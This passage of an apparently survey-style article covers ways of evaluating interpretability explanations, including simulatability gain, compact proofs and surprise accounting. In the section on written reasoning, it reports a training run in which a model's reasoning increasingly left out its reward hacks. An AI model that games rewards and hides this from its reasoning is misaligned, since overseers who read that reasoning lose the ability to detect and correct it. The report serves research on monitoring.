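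If c₀ is 0.8, a cosine of 0.9 gives a score of 0.5. Another common score, the share of variance explained, includes a similar correction, because a method that always returns the average activation gets 0. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* reports scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 on this measure for autoencoders that use three of Anthropic's Claude models.

These scores are well above those of an empty description, but the same paper criticizes them for comparing lists of numbers rather than claims. Suppose the description is "a French chef complains about an overcooked steak", but the text never indicated that the chef was French. The words "chef" and "steak" might be enough for a good reconstruction, so the false detail would lower the score little, if at all.

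*Train the Model, Not the Reader* addresses this by judging separately whether each claim in a description is true of the activation and grounded in it. Its tests cover 1,517 claims about ordinary web text, as well as artificial stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, where the correct content of every activation is known exactly. Checking individual claims would not be enough either, because a description with a single safe claim could pass. The reconstruction score penalises that description for what it leaves out, so the two scores work better together.

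*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests descriptions more directly, by whether they help someone infer a fact that the text doesn't state. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to identify an essay writer's native language from nine possibilities. The researchers gave it either the English essay or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from reading that essay. They ran the tests for hidden attributes like this one with 32 wordings of the question, and the model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost every wording.

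This comparison is demanding because the alternative to the description was the full text. The result is good evidence that the descriptions make explicit something missing from the model's answers to direct questions. But the verbaliser started as a copy of Qwen3-8B, so it may have drawn some of the inferences itself. The result also doesn't show that the model uses information about a writer's native language for anything.

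### Predicting a model's answers to related questions

When a language model explains one of its answers, a reader can use the explanation to predict its other answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though that answer is correct.

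In one real example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there, but when asked, GPT-4 said it was not.

Chen and colleagues had language models write several related questions for each explanation, ten of them in the tests that used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. Annotators then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied. They could use common sense to fill gaps, for example that pigs are omnivores, but had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant. Write C* for the questions that the explanation settles, h(x′) for the answer it implies to question x′, and o(x′) for the model's actual answer. Then

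$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = o(x')\big],$$

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{\substack{x', x'' \in C^* \\ x' \neq x''}} \alpha(x', x'').$$

Precision is the share of settled questions on which the model answers as expected. Generality measures how varied these questions are. The function α gives the similarity of two questions, such as the share of words they have in common. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it settles more varied questions.

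Neither score penalizes an explanation for the questions it leaves unsettled. Suppose a vague explanation settles two of ten questions, both correctly, while an explicit one settles all ten, eight of them correctly. The vague explanation has the higher precision, 100% against 80%. Its generality can also be high, because two questions are enough to calculate it and those two may have no words in common. But if the observer tosses a coin for each unsettled question, the vague explanation leads to only six correct predictions on average, and the explicit one to eight. Unsettled questions were common in practice. For StrategyQA, only about 59% of the questions remained after filtering.

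The related questions also come from the explanation itself, so each explanation is tested on different questions. An explanation that makes a narrow claim tends to be tested on questions about that claim.

#### The 2023 results

To check that precision could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and forced it to explain the wrong answer. Its normal explanations had a precision of 83.4%, compared with 38.2% for the forced ones. Precision can clearly detect explanations that contradict the model's behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that it can detect explanations too vague to contradict anything.

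The models in the study are now several generations old. On StrategyQA, GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77% and GPT-4's between 81% and 84%. Precision differed little between models writing their reasoning before answering and explaining the answer afterwards. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to a post, precision was higher even though the models were less accurate at the task.

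Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible each explanation was. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.01. The correlation between different people's plausibility ratings was 0.39, so disagreement among raters doesn't explain the lack of a relationship. Training a model to write explanations that people like might therefore not make them more precise. Precision also had almost no correlation with generality.

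### The gain over having no explanation

Even without an explanation, an observer can often guess what a model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues therefore have each observer predict the model's answer twice. The observer always sees the original question, the model's answer to it and the related question, but sees the explanation only for the second prediction. If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the simulatability gain is A₁ − A₀. A gain of ten points is harder to achieve when the observer was already right 85% of the time, so they divide by the largest gain possible:

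$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

This is the normalised simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is one third.

An explanation scores 0 if it is empty or too vague to change any prediction. Every question counts, so the observer has to guess when an explanation doesn't settle the answer, and vagueness no longer removes hard cases from the test. In the example of the vague and explicit explanations, an observer who would otherwise guess at random has an A₀ of 50%. The vague explanation raises accuracy to 60% and scores 0.2, while the explicit one raises it to 80% and scores 0.6.

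A false explanation can score below 0 if it makes an observer's predictions less accurate. Suppose a model's explanation is that it predicts a patient's risk of heart disease from age alone, when it really relies on the type of chest pain. An observer who believes this might fall from 70% accuracy to 55%, which gives a score of −0.5. Scores can never exceed 1, but they can fall far below −1. If the observer was right 90% of the time without the explanation and is always wrong with it, the score is −9.

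#### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The related question in each pair described a similar case from the same dataset, usually one that differed in at most two features. Five language models acted as observers, including four of the 18.

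On average, explanations improved predictions for every model, with normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Gains rose with model size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend with size among the proprietary models. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable, because a model may give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8%, while the model's explanations achieved 35.6%.

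The average gain also differed widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes cases but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. For one Gemma model, the explanations of moral choices lowered accuracy, giving a score of −30.4%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

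Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in about 5–15% of cases, with the highest rates among the smallest models. The definition includes explanations where all five observers would have been wrong anyway, so some of these explanations may simply have failed to help.

### Explanations from a different model

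A gain above 0 could also come from general information about the subject. For example, an explanation that mentions the main risk factors for heart disease may help an observer predict almost any competent model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The second model was explaining its own answer and had no access to the first model's internals, so its explanation contained no information about the first model beyond the answer they shared.

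| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from outside explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations improved predictions of their answers more than other models' explanations did, and the differences were statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both expected an employee to leave a job soon. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time in the job, while Claude listed several factors, including low pay and education. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee with longer service and more education. All five observers predicted a model's answer correctly from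 its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

But the outside explanations achieved around nine tenths of the gain. The models' own explanations remove only about 3–6% of the errors that remain with the outside ones, and only this improvement is specific to the particular model. The rest of the gain seems to come from considerations that capable models share, which an observer can learn about from any of them. A generic explanation can therefore do quite well on this test, although an empty one scores 0.

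### How the score depends on the questions and the observer

What the score measures depends on how close the related questions are to the original. If they are very close, an explanation can score well by describing the model's behaviour in a small region. Mayne and colleagues found that the normalised gain fell steadily as they allowed more features to differ. If the questions are too far away, they test things the explanation did not need to include. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model concludes that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. Whether the model will also say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill depends on the weight it assigns to the bill, which is irrelevant to the original question.

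The gain also depends on the baseline. When observers in one experiment didn't see the model's original answer, Qwen3-0.6B had the highest gain, although it had the lowest in the main test. It gave nearly the same answer to every question in a dataset, so much of its apparent gain came from observers learning that answer, which they could have done without any explanation.

Better observers also gain less, even after normalisation. The last column here follows from the two accuracies that Mayne and colleagues report for each observer:

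| Observer | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

The two stronger observers made far fewer predictions than the others, so the comparison is not exact. One reason for the difference is that weaker observers too often predicted that a model would change its answer. When a model had given the same answer to both questions, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a different one 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 17% and 12%. An explanation can therefore improve predictions partly by correcting an observer's bias, without revealing how the model decides. The ranking of models by their explanations was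 largely the same across observers, so it is more reliable than the size of any one gain.

#### Human observers

If an explanation is meant to help people, the observers should be people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to related questions, first without its explanation and then with it. The study used 50 original questions with seven kinds of variation, such as replacing a key term, changing "all" to "some", or adding a relevant fact.

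Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. With 700 predictions in each condition, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of six across question types, but each type had only 100 predictions. Meanwhile, participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The participants' comments suggest why confidence and accuracy diverged. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. In other cases they were persuasive but irrelevant. One participant read a comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and took it to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth count this as one of the cases where an explanation led someone to abandon a correct prediction.

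In the same study, language models acting as observers gained much more, about 30 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger. A language model's predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, little better than chance for yes-or-no answers. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but those annotators had the more constrained task of deciding what an explanation implied. A large gain for an automated observer is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a person.

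### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, to look for signs of trouble. This reasoning can mislead without being false. If a model rejects a loan application because of both income and postcode, but its reasoning discusses only income, every sentence may be true. A test that checks only for false statements would give this reasoning a perfect score, as it would an empty explanation.

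Simulatability gain can detect the omission if some of the related questions change the postcode, because an observer who doesn't know that the postcode matters will make mistakes. If the questions never change it, the omission doesn't lower the gain. Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help the observer. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that the raw reasoning, which averaged 722 words, led to smaller gains than the 135-word explanations the models gave users.

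Researchers more commonly test for omissions by planting a cue in the question, such as a hint that points to a particular answer. If the cue influences the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Mayne and colleagues object that such cues influence newer models less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. The test also covers only the factor the researchers planted.

In 2025, Meek and colleagues proposed scoring verbosity together with faithfulness. By verbosity they mean whether the reasoning lists every factor needed to solve the task, rather than how many words it uses. Reasoning that mentions two of the five facts a problem depends on may be faithful about both but will get a low verbosity score. Meek and colleagues found that models could appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they left out key factors. Combining the scores penalises reasoning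 that avoids mistakes by saying little. However, the factors needed to solve a task do not include shortcuts that avoid it, so a model that finds the answer key could list all five facts without mentioning the key.

Training can make this kind of omission more common. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, in which a model gets a high training score without doing the task as intended. The model's reasoning failed to mention 11.2% of its reward hacks at the start of training and 36.4% by the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

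These are shares of the reward hacks, not of all the model's answers. Over the same period, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Anyone who counted only the hacks it discussed would have thought its behaviour was improving.

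The run was small and not part of any production model, but Google could compare it with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer depend on the written reasoning. The model there mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which supports the view that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking in the original run. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

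## Proofs of performance: length against tightness

Related questions and planted cues reveal a gap in an explanation only if someone thinks to include the right case, but a proof can cover every possible input. Hadad and colleagues, for example, proved that some circuits match their models throughout a region of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead turns an explanation into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least some number b, then judges the explanation by how short the proof is and how close b is to the true accuracy.

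In symbols, the theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}_{M(x) = y(x)}\big] \ge b,$$

where M(x) is the model's answer to input x, y(x) is the right answer and D is a stated distribution of inputs. The proof has two parts. A general argument, which applies to any model with the same architecture, establishes that a certain calculation on the weights never returns more than the true accuracy. The other part is a record of that calculation for one particular model. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in it. They measure tightness as b divided by the true accuracy.

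Proofs of a model's accuracy range between two trivial extremes. The bound "accuracy is at least 0%" needs no calculation and holds for every model, so researchers call it vacuous. A brute-force proof runs the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the model works. To improve on both, an explanation must allow a proof that is much shorter than brute force and still gives a bound well above zero.

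*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) requires the checking program to return a valid lower bound on the model's accuracy whatever explanation it receives, so an explanation can't pass just by asserting that the model is 99% accurate. A false explanation can make the bound loose but can't push it above the true accuracy.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

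Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check them all. On average, the models got 99.92% of inputs right.

The models all work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight in the head's attention by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without going through the head, has little effect.

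The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. They include brute force and the cubic proof, whose length grows with the cube of the number of possible values (here 64). The cubic proof relies on the head's output being a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers, which means that if no single smaller number can make the model answer wrongly, a mixture of them can't either. For the input 10, 50, 30, 20, it is enough to check sequences that combine 50 and the final 20 with copies of 10, and sequences that combine them with copies of 30. Since order hardly matters, the proof can also assume the worst order each time without weakening the guarantee much. The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.

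The other 100 strategies are sub-cubic, so they can't check every combination of three values and need an account of how the attention head selects a number. Because attention depends mainly on a number's size, a sub-cubic proof can group all the numbers that fall below the largest by at least some margin, typically between 1 and 5, and assume that the worst of them is present. It counts a sequence as a failure if the next-largest number is within that margin of the largest. It also assumes the worst case for the direct path instead of checking every pair of last number and largest number.

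| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without an averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude limit on the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.0003% | 2¹³ |

The guarantee in the last row covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. That is close to the 64 inputs that repeat one number four times, which the proof handles separately. The guarantee covers so few because this variant's limit on the direct path's contribution is too loose, even though that path contributes almost nothing to the real model's answers.

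The averaging step shows that the bound depends on the mathematician's skill as well as on the explanation. Suppose one part of a model adds y to a score and another part subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but taking the worst case of each part separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 10 = −10. The averaging step moves the predictable part of one term into the other before taking the worst cases, so most of the two terms cancels. This doubles the guaranteed accuracy, with a proof of about the same length and the same number of unexplained dimensions.

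Short proofs save more computation when there are more inputs. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would need about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### What a proof leaves unexplained

The unexplained dimensionality of a proof is the number of values it must calculate because the explanation does not predict them. Brute force must calculate 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof needs only tables of how each number affects the attention and the output. Three tables with 64 × 64 entries and two small ones for position contain 12,800 values, or roughly 2¹⁴. Unexplained dimensionality is close to a direct measure of an explanation's information content, since an explanation that rules out more possible models leaves fewer values to calculate.

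Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained. One exception is the proof that simplifies the attention table to its main pattern. It leaves the fewest dimensions unexplained of any proof in the table above, but at this size it is slightly longer than the ordinary sub-cubic proof and has a slightly looser bound.

A proof is also, in effect, a severe ablation that replaces everything the explanation leaves open with the values that would lower performance the most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Its result doesn't depend on a choice of replacement values, which greatly affected the circuit scores. However, the worst case may never occur in the actual model.

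Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding of the model tended to have looser bounds. They are shorter because they leave out detail, and they have to assume the worst case for whatever they leave out. Among proofs of the same kind, though, a more faithful explanation gave a tighter bound. For example, some proofs treat the attention table as a single pattern plus a small error, and their bounds tended to be tighter for models in which that pattern was more dominant. In the strategy with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness.

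### How small errors compound

The attention table is the product of four weight matrices. After removing the main patterns from each matrix, Gross and colleagues were left with four matrices that looked like noise. In the model they examined most closely, the product of these remainders changes the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the error does little harm. But finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices together, which is the work that a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. Other methods give a limit without examining every entry of the product:

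| Method | Limit on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and examine every entry | 1.85 (exact) |
| Multiply them, then use the most that the product can stretch any input | 10.7 |
| Find the most that each matrix can stretch an input, then multiply those four numbers | 43 |
| Carry a limit on the differences through one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Measure the overall size of each matrix, then multiply those four numbers | 2,732 |

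The scores of the numbers from 0 to 63 span only about 440, so an error of 2,732 could reverse the head's ranking of any two numbers. A proof that had to allow for an error that large would guarantee nothing. Even methods like the one that gives 97 reduced the guaranteed accuracy to about 32% when used for the attention error.

The separate limits are so large because they allow for the worst case, in which each matrix most amplifies the errors that the previous one enlarged most. Random matrices rarely combine this way. When Gross and colleagues filled the four remainders with random values, the largest difference averaged 1.31. That is a reasonable estimate of the true figure, 1.85, but it is too low to serve as a guarantee. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case limits with estimates of the typical case, though these would not be proofs.

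Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) writes the limit on the error after layer l as

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

where K_l is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, and δ_l limits the new error that arises there. If every layer can double the error it receives and adds up to 0.1, the limit after ten layers is 0.1 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 102.

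The same paper tries to avoid the need to write each proof by hand. It starts from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder except that a single set of features describes many layers at once. In principle, a fixed procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model. The errors of current crosscoders are too large to give a useful bound for a whole model, but the bounds within a single MLP layer are not vacuous.

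The attempt still produced a useful way to train dictionaries. Part of δ_l arises because the proof handles features one at a time, while in the model they interact, so the researchers trained dictionaries with a penalty on these interactions. They tested these dictionaries on a story-writing model with 33 million weights, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of the middle layer. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63% of the performance that the full dictionary recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary dictionary.

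### Modular addition and group operations

Most later proofs concern small networks that do arithmetic. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described what enters and leaves its MLP layer but not how the layer works. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under a curve, and with many neurons the total comes close to

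$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\Big[\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\Big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, φ varies from neuron to neuron, and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct remainder.

The true error of this approximation is between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues could prove only that it is at most 48% to 70%, but their calculation never runs the layer on the 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. They count any bound below 100% as non-vacuous. A fairer baseline is the 85% they report for a naive method, and most of their bounds improve on that too. The bounds are loose because the proof allows the curve to change at its maximum rate everywhere. Overestimates in one place partly cancel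 underestimates next to it, but the researchers don't know how to account for this without a lot of computation.

Wu and colleagues used proofs to compare two explanations of the same networks. They trained 100 networks to work out which of the 120 rearrangements of five objects results from doing two in succession. The older explanation described groups of inputs that each neuron responds to in the same way. Wu and colleagues found additional structure, which implies that a network's score for a candidate answer depends only on how that candidate differs from the right answer.

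Their checking program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the right answer's lead over the next-highest score. Because of the structure they had found, a single run gives this lead for all 14,400 pairs of inputs. The program then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than that limit, the real network must also be right.

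The older explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. The new one gave an average bound of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 for brute force. The average is misleading, because the bound was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks really did depart from the explanation. In the 55% of networks without such departures, the average bound was 91.7%.

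Interventions had not exposed the weakness of the older explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated the original interventions on a network that could not work the way the explanation described, they got qualitatively similar results. They conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against it. The older explanation was right about individual neurons but left many of their values open, and whoever turned it into a proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions about those values.

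### Whether loose bounds can still rank explanations

A proof is on the frontier between length and tightness if no known proof is both shorter and tighter. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a good explanation should push this frontier outward by allowing a tighter bound at the same length or a shorter proof of the same bound. The two trivial proofs do not move the frontier, because both are available without any explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also compare four approaches to interpretability against a list of virtues from the philosophy of science, and consider compact proofs promising because they measure accuracy and simplicity together. Jaburi also worked on the study of group operations.

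The main objection is that proof is too strict a test for large networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call informative bounds for much larger models a "gold standard" but acknowledge that nobody knows how to obtain them. Errors compound over dozens of layers, and the theorem requires a formal definition of a right answer, which does not exist for most of what people ask a language model.

Gross and colleagues reply that they offer compact proofs as a measure of understanding, and that the difficulties of proving things about a network are difficulties in understanding it. On this view, even a loose bound is useful for comparison. If two explanations lead to proofs of equal length, one guaranteeing 70% accuracy and the other 35%, the first is better supported, although neither bound is high enough for someone who needs a reliable model.

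This reply works only while the bounds on accuracy stay above zero. An explanation that is right about individual neurons and one that is wrong about everything can both get a bound of 0%. Researchers can partly avoid such ties by comparing bounds on the error within a single layer, as Yip and colleagues did, instead of bounds on the final accuracy.

Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why random errors don't compound. If they are right, a bound may be loose because of noise in the network, and in that case even a complete account of the algorithm would not tighten it.

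## Counting an explanation's cost and its error together

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation that supported Gross and colleagues' work, considers proofs unworkable for large networks because they must allow for the worst case. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes a weaker kind of argument, the heuristic explanation, which assumes that a system has no structure except what someone has pointed out. The result is a best guess that changes if someone finds more structure.

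For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives 1/10 as the best guess. A mathematician who found a pattern would revise that guess. Another example is the expression (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃), where each variable is true half the time. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so someone who treats the two as unrelated will estimate that the whole expression is true 1/16 of the time. Noticing that x₂ occurs in both brackets changes the estimate to 1/8, which is correct.

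Researchers already reason this way about circuits. If an early neuron that detects curves feeds a later one that does the same, they assume that no third neuron cancels the signal unless someone finds one. A proof would have to show that no such neuron exists. The center also produced a heuristic explanation of the small transformer that finds the largest of several numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are. But the true accuracy may be lower than a heuristic estimate, which can't happen with a proven bound.

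### Surprise accounting

An estimate can be accurate by luck, or because the explanation had many adjustable parts. Surprise accounting therefore charges for the explanation as well as for what it fails to explain:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so correctly calling a coin toss has a surprise of one bit. The surprise of the explanation measures how much of it happened to work out for no apparent reason. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who knows the explanation. These correspond respectively to the length and tightness of a proof, but they can be added because both are in bits.

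The center's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top half combines the inputs in pairs through seven gates. The bottom half does this with the same inputs but different gates, and a final gate combines the two halves. Although the gates look random, the circuit outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Cost of the explanation (bits) | Left unexplained (bits) | Total (bits) |
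|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could just as easily have been "false", so each adds one bit of error. Stating that the final gate is an OR and not an AND takes one bit. An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining error is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits.

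Pairing each gate input in the top half with the corresponding one in the bottom half reveals a pattern in the NOT gates. In the eight pairs nearest the circuit's inputs, exactly one member has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both have one or neither does. Stating these 15 facts takes 15 bits. They imply that the signals entering the two halves are exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. The outputs of two corresponding gates stay opposed if the gates are of different types, but the opposition disappears if they are of the same type. Nobody has yet noticed a pattern in the gate types, so the best guess is that the correlation halves at each of the three layers, which leaves −0.125 at the final gate. The probability of "true" rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, and 91.17 bits remain.

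The last step is to notice that wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Specifying this takes seven bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, the bottom half is then the negation of the top half. Either a statement or its negation must be true, so nothing remains to explain.

The 15 facts about NOT gates were all correct, but they improved the total by only 0.08 bits until the facts about AND and OR gates were added. A researcher who kept only discoveries that immediately improved the total by a useful amount would have discarded the facts about NOT gates.

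#### Silence and lookup tables

An empty explanation takes no bits to state but leaves all 256 bits unexplained. A lookup table, which lists the output for every input, leaves nothing unexplained but takes 256 bits to state because it records each output as a separate fact. Both total 256 bits, so the 23-bit explanation is better than either.

A lookup table is good enough when no explanation has a lower total. If a network has memorised arbitrary facts, such as phone numbers, a list may be the best explanation. If the network also generalises to new cases, an explanation of how it does so may have a lower total than the list. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, the center doesn't expect anyone to improve on treating the output as random.

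Researchers can judge whether a better explanation is likely to exist by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. The designer of this circuit chose the top half at random, negated it to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR. That fixed the final gate, the 15 relations between NOT gates and the seven between the other gates, 23 yes-or-no choices in total. There is therefore no reason to expect an explanation with a total surprise below 23 bits.

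#### Minimum description length

Statisticians use a similar sum to choose between models. The principle of minimum description length favours the hypothesis H that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data with its help. Ayonrinde and colleagues used this idea to choose the size of a dictionary. The center compares its own sum to the Bayesian information criterion, a related score that charges a statistical model for each free parameter as well as for poor fit.

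Surprise accounting, though, is meant to assess explanations of why a particular arrangement of gates behaves as it does. If the data are the circuit's 256 outputs, the shortest description is a program that ignores its input and prints "true". That program describes the outputs perfectly but doesn't explain why the gates produce them. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given, so substituting a simpler circuit with the same outputs can't lower the total.

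### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) applies this standard to trained networks. AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. The center treats an explanation of a network's good performance as a mechanistic estimate of that performance, which researchers deduce from the network's structure instead of inferring from sample runs. It counts a network as fully understood if the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

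The networks it has studied longest read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest:

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of a handmade network | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Full, at about 40 bits |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, using more neurons | Some features, no adequate estimate of accuracy |

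With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second largest is simply the smaller one. The 10-parameter network gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Let Δ be its score for answering x₁ minus its score for answering x₀. The possible pairs of numbers form a plane, which the network divides into wedges that meet at the origin. In every wedge,

$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1,$$

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and differ from wedge to wedge. The explanation requires three sets of checks:

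- the signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of four of them is larger than 1 in size (14 bits);
- which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of four wedges (4 bits);
- that a₀ and a₁ agree to within about one part in 2¹¹ in the remaining two wedges, which contain the line where the two numbers are equal (22 bits).

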